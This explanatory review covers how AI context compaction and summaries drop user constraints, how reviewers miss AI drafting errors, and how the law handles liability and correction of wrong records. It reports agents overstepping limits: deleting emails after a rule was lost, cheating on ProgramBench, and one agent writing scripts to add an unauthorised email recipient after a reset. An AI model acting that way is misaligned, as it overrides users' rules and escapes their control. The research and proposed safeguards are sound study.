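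*Governance Decay* (2026) isolates the effect of the summary with a much shorter conversation of 5,900 tokens. An agent running on the model GLM never broke a policy when it had the full conversation. It broke the policy 60% of the time when it worked from a summary that omitted the policy, and never when the researchers added the policy back to the same summary. GLM's own summaries usually kept the policy, but the agent broke it 53% of the time when another model, DeepSeek, wrote the summary. An agent that seems well behaved may therefore become unsafe if its developer switches to a cheaper model for summaries.

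After compaction, violations rose most for rules specific to an organisation, from 0% to 50%. Violations of general safety norms, which models also learn in training, rose by only 6 percentage points.

### Real coding sessions

*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) examined 44 real sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A model extracted 269 constraints that users had stated before a compaction and judged that the next summary had dropped 19% of them. A model from a different developer judged that 24.5% had been dropped.

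The summaries dropped only 6.2% of feature requirements, which specify what to build. But they dropped 35.9% of process instructions, such as pausing for review between phases, and 36.8% of scope exclusions, such as leaving a particular file alone.

The study found only weak evidence that these losses changed what agents did. The agent violated 7 of the 24 dropped constraints that became relevant later (29%), compared with 26 of 137 that the summary had kept (19%), a difference that could easily be chance. Half of the dropped constraints never came up again, whereas the task in the inbox test led directly to the forbidden action.

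### Repeated compaction

Salle and colleagues also followed agents through many compactions on ProgramBench, a test in which an agent has to rebuild an existing program from scratch. Three rules against cheating forbid the agent from copying the original, using the internet or submitting work that isn't its own. On average, the first summary dropped 0.92 of the three rules. The average rose to 1.93 by the tenth compaction, 2.41 by the fifteenth and 2.65 by the thirtieth. Because each summary drew on the one before, a lost rule could not easily return.

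However, some of this rise probably reflects which models were still compacting their context. Claude Opus 4.6 dropped an average of 0.51 of the three rules per summary and never dropped all three in a single summary. GPT-5.4 dropped an average of 1.76, and GPT-5.3-Codex dropped 2.73 and lost all three in 80% of its summaries. The two GPT models also compacted much more often. At the lowest threshold, GPT-5.3-Codex averaged about 28 compactions per run and Claude about 5, so the later averages come mostly from models that dropped more rules from the start.

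Lost rules are also a poor explanation for much of the cheating. Ten of the 12 Claude runs that broke a rule did so before the first compaction. Among runs that had broken no rules before a compaction, agents broke a rule before the next one in 0.6% of cases where the summary had dropped that rule and 0.3% of cases where it had kept it. The difference could again be due to chance.

### Why the two studies differ

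The summaries in the real coding sessions kept 81% of constraints, compared with an average of 17% in the tests by Wang and colleagues. The choice of models probably explains much of the gap. Wang and colleagues mostly tested small open models, and the one proprietary model kept about half of the constraints on average and nearly all in its best setting.

The studies also counted different kinds of constraints. Feature requirements made up 36% of the constraints in the coding sessions, but Wang and colleagues would treat most of these as part of the task. Without feature requirements, 173 constraints remained, and the summaries still kept about 74% of them. Salle and colleagues also told judges to accept a constraint that the summary clearly implied, while Wang and colleagues required it to appear as an instruction.

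Another difference is that Wang and colleagues inserted their constraints into existing conversations. A rule about metric units looks irrelevant in the middle of a debugging session, whereas a real user's rule usually concerns the work and may come up again. But the researchers also tested 126 constraints that people had written in real reports of software problems, and no method kept more than 28.6% of them, so inserted constraints account for only part of the gap.

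The same is true of stitching separate conversations together. It made the chat setting unusually hard, but the open models still kept no more than 19.6% of constraints in the 100,000-token research conversations, which were single sessions. Neither study ran the same constraints through both sets of models, so the size of each effect is unknown. The coding sessions are the better guide for someone using a leading coding agent, and even there more than a third of the instructions about what to leave alone disappeared.

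### Enough to continue

Salle and colleagues suggest that a model writing a summary keeps what the agent needs to continue the task. Constraints are often needed only to continue it correctly, which would explain why feature requirements survived so much better than scope exclusions. A simpler possibility is that a finished feature gets into the summary as part of the work done so far, without the model treating it as an instruction. When the agent rightly leaves a file alone, there is no work to report.

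Asking a model to include constraints in its summary doesn't reliably work. On ProgramBench, Salle and colleagues prompted models to include constraints that should persist, but the models still dropped them.

Models also lose information that the agent needs to continue. In *CompAct-Bench*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) took 200 tasks that an agent had solved in all three attempts and interrupted each one partway through. They had 12 recent models compress the history to about a tenth of its length, then let the agent continue with no more steps than the original run had needed. The agent finished 56.7% of the tasks on average, and 68.5% with summaries by the best model, Claude Opus 5.

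The losses depended on whether the agent's progress was saved outside the conversation. In coding tasks, where finished work was saved in files, success rose from 64.0% when the interruption came early to 86.1% when it came late. In web searches, where the findings existed only in the conversation, success fell from 52.9% to 34.6%. In more than half of the runs that failed early, the summary had presented something unresolved as settled, which left the agent no reason to keep checking it.

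### A separate list of constraints

Wang and colleagues propose keeping side constraints in a separate list. A small model, Qwen3.5-9B, checks each user message as it arrives for instructions meant to outlast the current request. When it finds one, it writes the constraint in one sentence and records the user's words that support it. The software attaches the list to the summary at each compaction.

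The list kept 93.7% of constraints in tool use, 95.1% in research and 90.3% in chat. Compliance rose from about 54% to 93–96%. Reading the user's messages took at most 13 seconds per conversation. When the ordinary summary prompt included an instruction to preserve constraints, retention in chat rose only from 1.3% to 24.8% for one model and from 3.3% to 37.6% for another.

These results may be optimistic, because each test constraint began with "For the rest of this session", the kind of signal the small model checked for. A real user is more likely to write "don't touch the billing code" without saying for how long. The list was weakest on constraints about actions, such as waiting for approval before sending a message, and kept 88% of them on average. The method as described adds new constraints and skips duplicates but doesn't remove old ones. If the user later says "fine, delete them",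 the original ban on deleting them could stay on the list.

### Keeping the user's own words

Another option is to keep the user's messages word for word and summarise only the rest. No model has to decide what counts as a constraint, and a hedge or a retraction stays as the user wrote it. In the tool-use conversations that Wang and colleagues built, users wrote only about 9 of 120 turns, so keeping all of their messages might take little room. Keeping them all would be harder in a long chat or when users paste in whole documents.

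In every test, Chen and colleagues carried the original task instruction forward this way, so their results don't show how much it helped. Other experiments suggest it would help a lot. When Wang and colleagues placed the constraint directly after the summary, compliance was between 93.5% and 99.7%. In the inbox test, however, the agent still deleted emails in 13 of 100 continuations after a reminder.

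Saving the full conversation in a file that the agent can open is less promising. Salle and colleagues found that this didn't improve task scores over an ordinary summary. They didn't report its effect on constraints, but an agent that sees no mention of a rule has little reason to search the file for it.

### Rule files and permissions

Users can also put lasting rules in a file that the software reloads from disk. Pi sends files such as AGENTS.md with every request, so the rules in them don't depend on the summary. *What survives /compact in Claude Code* reports a small test by a user called rulestack. The project's main rule file came back after all eight compactions, but the text of a skill, a set of instructions the user had loaded during the session, was missing after two. After the deletions, Yue's agent saved her approval rule to its memory file, and Tom's Hardware points out that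 this file would survive compaction. This approach doesn't protect the many rules that people make up as they go along and type only into the chat.

*AI Agent Context Resets Need Fresh Permission Checks* (Zava, 2026) argues that after every compaction or reset, software should reload both the task and the agent's permissions before the agent can use another tool. Zava cites an OpenAI report from October 2026 about an agent whose context was reset partway through a task. The agent turned to an unrelated, malicious task and wrote scripts to add an unauthorised recipient to an outgoing email, but never ran them. Zava also advises developers to force a reset in a test environment and watch what the agent does next.

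Even after a rule is reloaded, the model may not follow it. Soldani (2026), in *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, distinguishes an instruction in a project file, which is a preference, from a permission rule, which the software enforces. If the delete tool in the inbox test had required the user's approval each time, the agent could not have deleted anything on its own, whatever the summary had left out. But software can enforce only constraints it can recognise, so it can block a delete command but can't easily tell whether an agent has followed an instruction to cite primary sources.

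## Whether signers and readers catch the errors

An AI agent may act on its summary before anyone reads it. When a summary goes to people, the organisation behind it usually promises that somebody will check it. Directors approve their minutes, ministers say that asylum officials read the whole file, and the usual reassurance about AI scribes, as Fox and colleagues note, is that a clinician signs every note. Fox and colleagues verified errors in nearly a third of the drafts they audited, so a lot depends on the clinician catching them.

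The promise holds only if reviewers remember what people said or can reopen the source, and have time to compare it with the draft. They must also look for missing facts as well as false ones, and reading the draft must not change what they believe happened.

### When the draft changes the memory

Signers often check a draft against memory alone. Sim, Eiger and Kohno (2026), in *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation*, tested whether a wrong summary can alter that memory. Participants watched one of two 25-second animated clips in which a red car turned at a junction and hit a pedestrian. The car faced a stop sign in one clip and a yield sign in the other. Between 24 and 48 hours later, participants read a summary that named either the right sign or the wrong one, then answered questions about the original clip. The main analysis covered 328 American adults.

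Among participants who had read an accurate summary, 83.6% chose the correct sign, compared with 44.8% of those who had read a misleading one. Guessing between the two options would have given about 50%. Participants generally remembered the clip, averaging 91.4% on 11 questions about other details.

The 39-percentage-point gap probably overstates the harm compared with reading no summary, because an accurate summary may have refreshed people's memories. Some participants may also have remembered the right sign but trusted the text over their own memory. A reviewer who did the same would still leave the error in the record.

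The researchers told some participants that AI had written the summary and others that a professional transcriber had. Khusainov (2026) reports on the Russian site Medical Insider that among people who read the wrong sign, 46.3% of the first group and 43.4% of the second answered correctly, a difference that was not significant. A disclaimer like the one Utah requires on police reports may therefore do little to protect the memory of an officer who reads the draft.

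SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026) notes that the researchers edited the summaries to include the wrong sign. The experiment shows what such an error can do, but not how often real errors have this effect.

In a separate part of the study, ChatGPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite each summarised both clips five times. Nineteen of the 20 summaries omitted the collision, and on average they left out 51.6% of the central details. According to one, the pedestrian never entered the road. Eiger, quoted in Neuroscience News' *Flawed AI Summaries Distort Eyewitness Memory* (2026), worried that police departments may be using such tools without rigorous testing. Two short cartoons and one prompt can't give a general error rate, and the Gemini model is old and lightweight. The experiment also didn't test whether someone who had watched the clip would notice the missing collision. They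 probably would, since it was the main event, whereas a road sign is easy to misremember.

Asking a chatbot about the summary could make matters worse. In an experiment described by the MIT Media Lab, chatbots that slipped misinformation into a conversation produced significantly more false memories than misleading text did. The researchers designed those chatbots to mislead people, so the result shows a risk but doesn't establish how ordinary chatbots behave.

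### Planted errors in replies to patients

Doctors who can edit a draft before it goes out still miss many errors. Biro and colleagues tested this in 2025 with 20 primary care doctors in the Baltimore-Washington area. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal Messages?*, each doctor handled 18 simulated patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply. Four of the drafts contained errors, and the researchers checked whether the doctors fixed them before sending the reply.

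On average, the doctors missed two thirds of the faulty drafts. At least 13 of the 20 doctors missed each of the four, so a single unusually subtle error can't explain the result. Only one doctor corrected them all. Yet 90% of the doctors agreed that the drafts were trustworthy, and 75% agreed that they were safe to use.

The simulation used draft replies rather than summaries, and a doctor who knew the patient might have caught more errors. But it tests the task that a signature is meant to guarantee, which is reading a plausible text and correcting what is wrong. The doctors' favourable opinions are also a reason to be wary of surveys in which users vouch for a tool's accuracy.

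### The time a real check takes

Reading a draft is quick. *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department* estimates that reading its 248 notes, which have a median length of 168 words, would take 3.1 hours. That is about 45 seconds per note, which is long enough to see whether the note makes sense.

Comparing a summary with the conversation takes much longer than reading the summary alone. If people speak at about 150 words a minute, a 15-minute consultation produces about 2,250 words. At the reading speed assumed in the emergency study, about 240 words a minute, reading the transcript would take more than nine minutes. Few doctors have that long to spare after each patient, and a tool that required so much checking would save little time.

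*For the record*, a review of voice technology in dentistry and wider healthcare, reports that clinicians in a simulation spent an average of 4.5 minutes editing each draft. At that rate, a doctor who sees 20 patients a day would spend an hour and a half editing.

Unused drafts take up time too. In *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025), 75 health professionals in New York used 19.4% of the replies that AI drafted for them. The software drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that received no reply, which gave staff more text to look at. Errors in drafts can also take up doctors' time, according to Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026), which is based on 146,000 conversations between patients and their doctors.

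### What a low edit rate can mean

Few institutions measure how many errors reviewers catch, so they may look at how much reviewers edit the drafts instead. A low edit rate may mean that the drafts are good or that the review is shallow.

Let e be the share of drafts that contain an error and c the share of those that the reviewer corrects. Then:

Drafts corrected = e × c

Drafts signed with an error = e × (1 − c)

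Three very different situations produce the same number of corrections:

| Drafts with an error (e) | Share of these corrected (c) | Drafts corrected | Signed with an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | All | 10% | 0% |
| 30% | One third | 10% | 20% |
| 50% | One fifth | 10% | 40% |

A manager who sees only the third column can't tell these situations apart. The one-third rate in the middle row is roughly the rate at which doctors caught errors in the simulation by Biro and colleagues.

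Real edit rates also vary too much between people to reflect only the quality of the drafts. In the pilot that Taylor describes, the average share of words that individual doctors changed ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. Specialty explains part of this range, since the median was 8.3% in family practice and 34.4% among ear, nose and throat doctors. The software may have suited the ear, nose and throat notes less well.

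*Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (2026) sorted 207 clinicians by how much they changed the everyday and clinical terms in their drafts. Most (175) edited moderately, and 28 edited heavily, probably because they were restructuring whole notes. The other four changed almost nothing. Their drafts may have needed few changes, but a hospital should compare these clinicians' notes with the recordings first.

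A high edit rate doesn't prove careful checking either. A signer can change many words without changing any facts, for example by replacing "high blood pressure" with "hypertension" throughout a note. Deleting a wrongly inserted "not" reverses the meaning of a sentence but counts as only one changed word.

Outside medicine, even this crude measure can be hard to get. If police software doesn't save first drafts, for example, nobody can tell how much an officer edited them.

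### What reviewers contribute

Someone who took part in a conversation knows things that an automatic checker can't find in the transcript. A doctor remembers where the patient pointed, and a manager knows what "hold off" meant. The evidence suggests reviewers use this knowledge.

In the emergency department study, doctors added 18,140 words to the drafts and deleted 2,274. The median note gained 50 words and lost none. The doctors evidently noticed that much was missing, even though *For the record* warns that omissions are especially hard to spot. Some of the additions may have been findings that nobody had spoken aloud, and we can't tell from the word counts what the doctors overlooked.

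Reviewers may also restore some of the uncertainty that models remove. *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026) compared AI drafts with the notes clinicians signed. Where clinicians replaced part of a draft, they added hedges more often than they removed them, and the new wording tended to be less certain. The size of the shift varied by vendor. The comparison doesn't show that the clinicians hedged the right statements, since a doctor may add "possible" to match what she told the patient or to protect herself from a lawsuit.

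*Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* reports that clinicians spent more effort correcting errors and restoring details when their work involved complex diagnoses or drew closer scrutiny from insurers and lawyers. They edited the assessment and plan most, which other clinicians act on. Some used the AI scribe only for sections where they considered it reliable. Scrutiny can make a note more careful, but an edit that satisfies an insurer can also make the note a less accurate record of the visit.

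The most impressive figure in favour of review comes from speech recognition, an older technology. *For the record* cites a study of speech-recognition notes in which human review cut clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. However, these errors are often easy to spot because a misheard word tends to make nonsense of the sentence. A summary that lists a planned heart test as completed still makes sense, so reviewers probably catch a smaller share of such errors.

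### Readers who see the summary first

Many people who rely on a summary never sign it, and they read it before the source, if they open the source at all. Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *First Impressions*, measured how much that order matters in online shopping. They asked 278 Americans to consider four products for a friend. For each product, participants read the description, then an AI summary of customer reviews and four of the reviews themselves, in either order. They rated the product on a five-point scale after each step. The researchers used positive and negative versions of each summary, based on real ones from Amazon, so that some contradicted the reviews.

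The researchers estimate that a summary shifted people's attitudes by about 0.9 points when it came before the reviews and 0.4 points when it came after. The reviews had about the same influence in either position. When the two conflicted, people changed their attitude in 77.5% of cases after reading the reviews and 53.8% after reading the summary. So a misleading summary did not permanently settle people's opinions if they went on to read the source, which the study's design ensured they did. Wang, Goyal and colleagues cite earlier research in which people clicked on fewer search results when an AI summary appeared above them.

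Participants often underestimated the summary's effect. They ranked it as more helpful than the reviews in 15.6% of cases, but it influenced them more than the reviews did in 27% to 28%. The analysis was exploratory, and "helpful" isn't the same as "influential", since a shopper can find a complaint unhelpful and still be put off by it. Even so, the result is a further reason to doubt the asylum officials who said AI summaries had not influenced their decisions.

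Most participants already preferred human reviews to the AI text, so telling them to be more sceptical might not have helped. Wang, Goyal and colleagues suggest showing people afterwards which source had changed their rating.

### Designing a better review

Reviewing a draft soon after the event should help, because the reviewer has a fresher memory to compare it with. In experiments published in 1978, Elizabeth Loftus and colleagues showed people slides of a car accident and gave some of them misleading information about a road sign. The misleading information distorted people's memories more when it came just before the memory test than when it came immediately after the slides. This supports early review only indirectly, since a signer reads the draft and judges it at the same time, but it counts against the custom of approving minutes a month later.

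There is better evidence for going back to the source. In *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception* (Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues, 2026), 432 people read an accurate summary of a domestic-violence incident and, a day later, an AI-written police report that was either accurate or contained misinformation. The misinformation impaired their memory and changed how they saw the incident, especially if they identified strongly with the police. Actively monitoring the report for errors and watching body-camera footage both largely reduced the harm. An officer at the end of a shift may look for errors less diligently than a volunteer in an experiment, so the footage seems more dependable.

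The design could also specify what a signer does before reading the draft. In the shopping experiment, a summary had much less influence on people who had already read the reviews. A social worker could similarly write down the main points of a visit before opening the draft, then check the draft against that list, which would also help her catch omissions. This would take a few minutes, so it makes most sense for the parts of a record that others act on, such as a treatment plan or a decision to visit a family again.

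Software could also use an AI judge to highlight the sentences most likely to be wrong. But a highlight can't mark a missing sentence, and reviewers might skim the unhighlighted text. A list of facts that appear in the transcript but not in the draft would address omissions more directly, although AI judges that work from such lists still miss most omissions.

A second reviewer would help less than one might expect. If each reviewer misses two thirds of errors, as in the simulation with doctors, and the two miss them independently, the share that gets past both is:

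0.67 × 0.67 ≈ 0.45

The true share would probably be higher, because two people reading the same fluent draft are likely to overlook the same things. Before paying for more reviewers, an institution could test its current ones by inserting known errors into a few drafts, as Biro and colleagues did, and counting how many the reviewers fix. It could then remove the rest before anyone files the record.

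## Who answers for a wrong record and how it is corrected

When someone signs a record without catching an error, the law generally treats the text as that person's own. Anyone harmed by the error may want compensation, which depends on who was at fault, and will usually want the record changed too.

### What a signature does

Someone who signs a text adopts it, and others can hold them to it as if they had written it. Lord Toulson (2013), in *Does Rectification require Rectifying?*, a lecture he gave as a UK Supreme Court judge, cites an English contract case from 1871 on this point. Under that case, someone who behaves as though he accepts the other side's terms has to keep to them, whatever he privately intended.

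The same idea applies to medical notes. *Malpractice Risks Associated with AI Generated Clinical Notes*, in the Washington Journal of Law, Technology & Arts, says that Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, requires the clinician responsible for a patient's care to review and sign entries in the record. This applies whether or not AI drafted them, so a doctor can't answer a complaint by blaming the software.

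A doctor who signs a machine-written note is liable for malpractice only if the software made a clinically significant error, the doctor failed to correct it, the note fell below the accepted standard of care, and the error harmed the patient. If a note wrongly lists an aspirin allergy and nobody acts on it, the patient has no claim.

Sign-off can also reduce the vendor's legal obligations. British guidance does not class a scribe as a medical device if it summarises a consultation for a clinician to review. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* that 27 scribes were in use, none of them regulated as medical devices. Healthwatch England, which represents patients, had found scribes getting drugs and diagnoses wrong.

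### From the speaker to the vendor

Suppose the company in the contract example loses a supplier it wanted to keep. A colleague approved the notes with the "Decision" line still in place, and that colleague's name is on them, but the manager, the company and the vendor also contributed. The manager spoke vaguely and perhaps never read the notes. The company chose the note-taking program and let staff act on its output. The vendor sold a program that recorded a suggestion as a decision.

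Speakers are generally responsible for what they said and not for a summary they never saw or adopted, though they often suffer most from its errors.

Social workers are in an especially awkward position among those who sign these records. Professional Social Work Magazine's *Social workers at risk of legal action over AI inaccuracies* reports a warning from the Ada Lovelace Institute that they could face "professional or legal repercussions" for transcription tools' errors. The institute found that employers and policymakers were leaving them to handle the risks alone. Information for Practice's *Social workers fully accountable for use of AI tools* (2026) summarises the finding as full accountability despite a lack of training and guidance. One social worker said her team was asked about time saved more often than about quality. Neither article describes a social worker who has lost a case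 or a licence over an AI error.

In England and the United States, an employer generally has to pay compensation for an employee's negligence at work, so a council would usually pay a family that won a claim. But any disciplinary finding would still be against the social worker.

Whether the employer can recover money from the vendor depends largely on their contract, which may cap the vendor's liability or make the customer responsible for checking every draft. Contracts can also limit what outsiders learn about errors, as they did for Fox and colleagues and for the Veterans Health Administration's researchers. A doctor may therefore have to answer for a scribe's mistakes without being able to find out how often it makes them.

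### Who should bear the risk

The main argument for holding signers responsible is that they were present for the conversation. A doctor knows whether she prescribed the antibiotic or only mentioned it, and neither the hospital nor the vendor can know that without a recording. Responsibility also gives her a reason to read the draft and the patient a named person to complain to. Social Work England's *Exploring artificial intelligence (AI) in social work practice* describes a debate over whether prescriptive guidance from the regulator would contradict the principle of holding social workers accountable.

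The argument for sharing responsibility is that organisations and vendors control most of what determines the error rate. They choose the product, write the note template and decide how many patients a doctor sees each day. They can also compare hundreds of notes, which is the only way to detect a slight bias or a fault that appears after an update. Healthcare Dive lists precautions that experts recommend to reduce liability, including a pilot before full deployment, central approval of products, staff training and continuing audits. An individual doctor can't take most of these precautions. James Arrowsmith, a lawyer quoted in Browne Jacobson's *AI transcription in social work records* (2026), also says the organisation is responsible for governance and training, and points out that even when a draft is 95% accurate, the risk lies in the remaining few per cent.

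The case for sharing responsibility seems stronger, because being present helps only if the signer notices the error. The doctors tested by Biro and colleagues missed most of the faulty drafts, and greater liability would not have given them a better memory or more time. A sensible division would hold signers responsible for errors that a reasonable check would catch, if they had the time and the source to make one. Organisations would be responsible for failing to provide that time and source, and vendors for faults that recur across many records. A patient might then have to sue three parties who blame each other. Making the organisation pay first, and letting it recover money from the others, would avoid this.

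### Court cases so far

Courts have had little opportunity to settle the question. Healthcare Dive reported in September 2026 that there were no public malpractice cases tied to AI scribes. Bill Satterwhite, a doctor and lawyer, told the site "that doesn't mean there are zero", because such claims can take a long time to work through the legal system.

Most of the known lawsuits are about recording people. Alston & Bird, a law firm, describes one filed in April 2026 against two Californian health systems, Sutter Health and MemorialCare, for allegedly recording patients illegally. An earlier case also involves an alleged error in a medical record. *Sharp HealthCare Sued Over AI Scribe, Patient Consent* reports that a patient, Jose Saucedo, accuses a San Diego health system of secretly recording consultations. He also alleges that his medical note falsely recorded his consent. If he is right,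 the clinic's note would have been false evidence against him on whether he consented.

### Rewriting a signed contract

Contract law has an old remedy for a document that misstates what people meant. It is called rectification, and it allows a court to change the words of a signed document. Toulson quotes the four things that a party has to show under English law:

1. Both sides had the same intention on a particular point, even if they had not yet made a binding agreement.
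2. They had outwardly expressed that shared intention.
3. They still had it when they signed.
4. By mistake, the document does not reflect it.

Gatehouse Chambers' *Rectification Rectified* (2019) describes how the court corrected two deeds in *FSHC v GLAS*. A company had promised to give a lender rights over a shareholder loan as security, but discovered years later that it had never signed the necessary document. In 2016 it signed two deeds to provide the missing security. The deeds also imposed further and more onerous obligations, which neither side noticed. The trial judge found that both sides had meant only to provide the security, so the judge removed those obligations, and the Court of Appeal agreed.

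The Court of Appeal also held that the test for intention depends on whether there was an earlier binding contract. If there was, a court asks what its words would mean to a reasonable reader. If there wasn't, the court asks what the parties actually intended and understood each other to intend. Toulson had preferred the reasonable observer's view in both situations.

The remedy could suit some AI errors. Suppose two firms agree on a call that one will deliver goods to the other in June if the port reopens, and a model drafts a contract that omits the condition. If both sign without noticing, a court could put the condition back. Correcting the contract would be much harder if one firm said it had dropped the condition before signing, because the two would then no longer have shared an intention.

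Courts require strong proof of a mistake before they correct a signed contract, because businesses need to rely on signed texts. English judges have asked for "convincing proof", and the Supreme Court of California has noted that courts generally require "clear and convincing proof", which is more than showing that a mistake is more likely than not. Hausfeld's *The Court Of Appeal offers clarity on test for contract rectification* therefore advises firms to keep minutes, notes and emails from their negotiations. But if a model wrote those minutes, they may contain the same mistake as the contract.

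A case from Trinidad shows how much can depend on which documents survive. *Charles Edward Porter and another v Robert Stokes* (Briggs, 2023) concerns a couple who bought land from a friend in 1982 under a deed that gave them no right to use the only track to the road. No surviving document mentions the problem until 24 years later, by which time the friend had died. The couple argued that the deed had left out three key words, and pointed to an earlier signed contract that included the track. The friend's son said that the contract was the mistake. The trial judge relied mainly on witnesses and refused to change the deed, but the Court of Appeal relied almost entirely on the documents and changed it. At the Privy Council in London, Lord Briggs wrote that the surviving documents were the right place to start after so long.

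### Correcting minutes after approval

Members can correct draft minutes by agreement before they approve them. After approval, they usually pass a resolution recording the correction and leave the signed text in place, so that later readers can see both. A director whose colleagues refuse a correction has to find other evidence, most obviously a transcript.

The company might reply that a rough transcript should not override a text the board has approved. Toulson describes a similar argument in *Britoil v Hunt*, a dispute over a North Sea oilfield. The parties had signed informal heads of agreement and then a long contract drafted by lawyers. One side wanted the contract changed to match the earlier document, but the majority of the court refused. Lord Justice Hobhouse objected that allowing such changes could let less formal and less careful drafts displace the final one.

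His reasoning fits minutes less well. A contract creates the parties' obligations, so the last version is normally what matters. Minutes report a meeting that has already happened, and a transcript is closer to what was said there. The law firm Bond, Schoeneck & King warns that differences between the transcript and the minutes may cast doubt on the minutes.

### Personal data and medical records

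People can also ask an organisation to correct the information it holds about them without going to court. The ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, explains the general right to rectification, and the Code of Federal Regulations' *Amendment of protected health information* (2020) sets out the American right for health records.

| | UK personal data | US health records |
|---|---|---|
| Time to respond | One month, or up to three for complex requests | 60 days, with one extension of up to 30 |
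| If the organisation refuses | It must give reasons, and the person can complain to the ICO or go to court | It must give reasons, and the patient can complain and add a statement of disagreement |
| Telling others about a correction | It must contact everyone it sent the data to, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort | It must make reasonable efforts to contact people the patient names and others who may rely on the error |

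EU law gives people a right much like the British one. The Irish Data Protection Commission explains in *The right to rectification* that this right also lets people have incomplete data completed, including by adding a supplementary statement. This matters because a summary may leave out the decisive fact even if every sentence in it is true.

British law defines inaccurate data as "incorrect or misleading as to any matter of fact". A recorded opinion is harder to challenge, as long as the record makes clear that it is an opinion and, where appropriate, whose. If a social worker says "I wonder whether he's drinking again" and the summary reads "he is drinking again", the summary has turned an opinion into a factual claim that the man can dispute.

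A record can be corrected without deleting the error. The ICO gives the example of a misdiagnosis, which should usually stay in the record beside the right diagnosis because it was part of the patient's treatment. An invented symptom was never part of the consultation, but it may still be worth keeping, clearly marked as false, if another doctor has already acted on it. In the United States, a clinic that accepts a correction must at least identify the affected record and attach or link the amendment.

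An American clinic can refuse a patient's request to correct a record if it decides that the record is accurate and complete, so the clinic is the first to judge its own note. It can also refuse if the disputed text is outside the set of records that patients have a right to inspect, or if another organisation created the text and is still available to correct it. A patient who disagrees can have a statement attached to the record. When the clinic later discloses the disputed information, it must include that statement or "an accurate summary" of it, so later readers may see only a summary of the patient's objection.

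### Knowing about the error and proving it

All these remedies depend on someone finding the error. *Her doctor's AI scribe put psychedelic mushrooms in her medical record* (Gefen, 2026) describes a patient who agreed to AI transcription and later found a false claim of drug use in a medical letter. She could object because she saw the letter. Asylum applicants in Britain do not see the summaries of their interviews, so they have no reason to ask for a correction.

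Even someone who has read the record may have no evidence against it. A patient can't easily prove that she never mentioned mushrooms, and her word may count for less than a note her doctor has signed. A recording would settle the matter, but she may have no right to hear it.

In August 2026, a trial court in Washington State ruled in *Raphael v. Mantei* on whether a patient could obtain an AI scribe's recording of her appointment. Henry's *Patients don’t have right to ambient AI recordings, court says* calls it one of the first such cases in the country. Gail Raphael wanted the recording of a video appointment in which her doctor withdrew from her care. The Washington State Legislature's disclosure exception covers information that a provider uses "solely" for purposes such as litigation, peer review or administration. The court held that helping a doctor write the record was an administrative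 purpose, so the clinic did not have to release the recording.

The American Medical Association had argued for this result. It compared the recording to dictation or handwritten notes, which contain none of the judgement that goes into the final note. The comparison is reasonable for a scribe's draft, but a recording also preserves the patient's words, which a doctor's rough notes do not. The ruling concerns one state's statute and does not bind courts elsewhere.

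### What to keep, and for how long

A recording can show that a note is wrong, but other material may be needed to show why.

| Material | What it could help to prove |
|---|---|
| Recording | What people said, though not always what they meant |
| First draft | Whether the software or the signer introduced the error |
| Prompt or note template | Whether the organisation's instructions invited the error, for example by asking for an examination section after a phone call |
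| Model version | Which other records may contain the same fault |

The first draft has to be saved when the software produces it, as California now requires of police. Running the recording through the software again won't recover that draft, because an AI scribe produces a different note each time, according to Healthcare Dive.

Keeping all this puts patients' privacy at risk. A consultation may include details about sex, drugs or a relative's illness that the doctor would rightly leave out of the note, and every stored copy can be leaked or used for another purpose. Van Alstin, in *Children's hospital sued for allegedly sharing patient conversations to train AI model*, reports on a class action that accuses Dayton Children's Hospital of letting the vendor of its scribe take recordings offsite and use them to improve the vendor's products.

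Recordings also create legal risk. *Always On*, published by the malpractice insurer ProAssurance, says that lawyers in most malpractice cases already request electronic messages and metadata, and predicts that full audio will be even more problematic for doctors. This legal risk is one reason law firms advise boards to discard their transcripts. But a recording can also clear a doctor whom a patient wrongly accuses, and an institution that deletes everything loses that protection.

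Keeping recordings for a limited time would reduce both drawbacks, but the period has to be long enough for someone to use the recordings. In the Sharp case, the vendor reportedly kept its data for 30 days. An American clinic has 60 days, and sometimes 90, to answer a request to amend a record, so the recording could be deleted before anyone at the clinic checks the note against it. The countdown to deletion should start only once the patient has received the note, and stop as soon as they dispute it.

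## Marking uncertainty about what was meant

A correction often comes after someone has acted on the wrong text. The person or program writing the summary can keep some errors out of the record by marking doubtful points instead of guessing. The right mark depends on why the point is doubtful.

### Four kinds of uncertainty

Suppose the manager in the contract meeting also said how much notice the supplier needs, but a door slammed and the number is inaudible. A summariser now has four different reasons for doubt.

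| Reason for doubt | In the contract meeting | What to put in the record |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can make out the words | The door drowned out the notice period | A blank, with a note that the recording is unclear |
| The words are clear but have two readings | "Hold off on renewing" could mean letting the contract lapse or waiting to sign | Both readings |
| The speaker had not decided | The manager said "probably" and was waiting for legal advice | An open question, with whatever it depends on |
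| The summariser may have made a mistake | The software may have got the discount wrong | A link to the passage |

When the length of a notice period is unclear, leaving it blank is better than guessing, because readers have no reason to check a plausible number. The same was true of the names and dates that AI scribes invented. The blank needs to be labelled as unclear, or readers may assume that nobody mentioned a notice period.

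When a phrase has two readings and the summariser picks one, people who read only the summary won't see the other. Even a pronoun can cause this. In a news report that Ding and colleagues used, Turkey insisted that a jet had ignored warnings to leave "its airspace". A model's summary changed this to "Syrian airspace", which is right only if "its" referred to Syria.

If the manager had not decided, "renewal is still open" is accurate, and the summariser can be sure of it. If the summary said something vaguer, such as "the position on renewal is unclear", readers would go back to the recording to look for a decision that isn't there.

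Nobody can mark a mistake they haven't noticed, so every line that someone might act on should link to its source, including lines that look correct.

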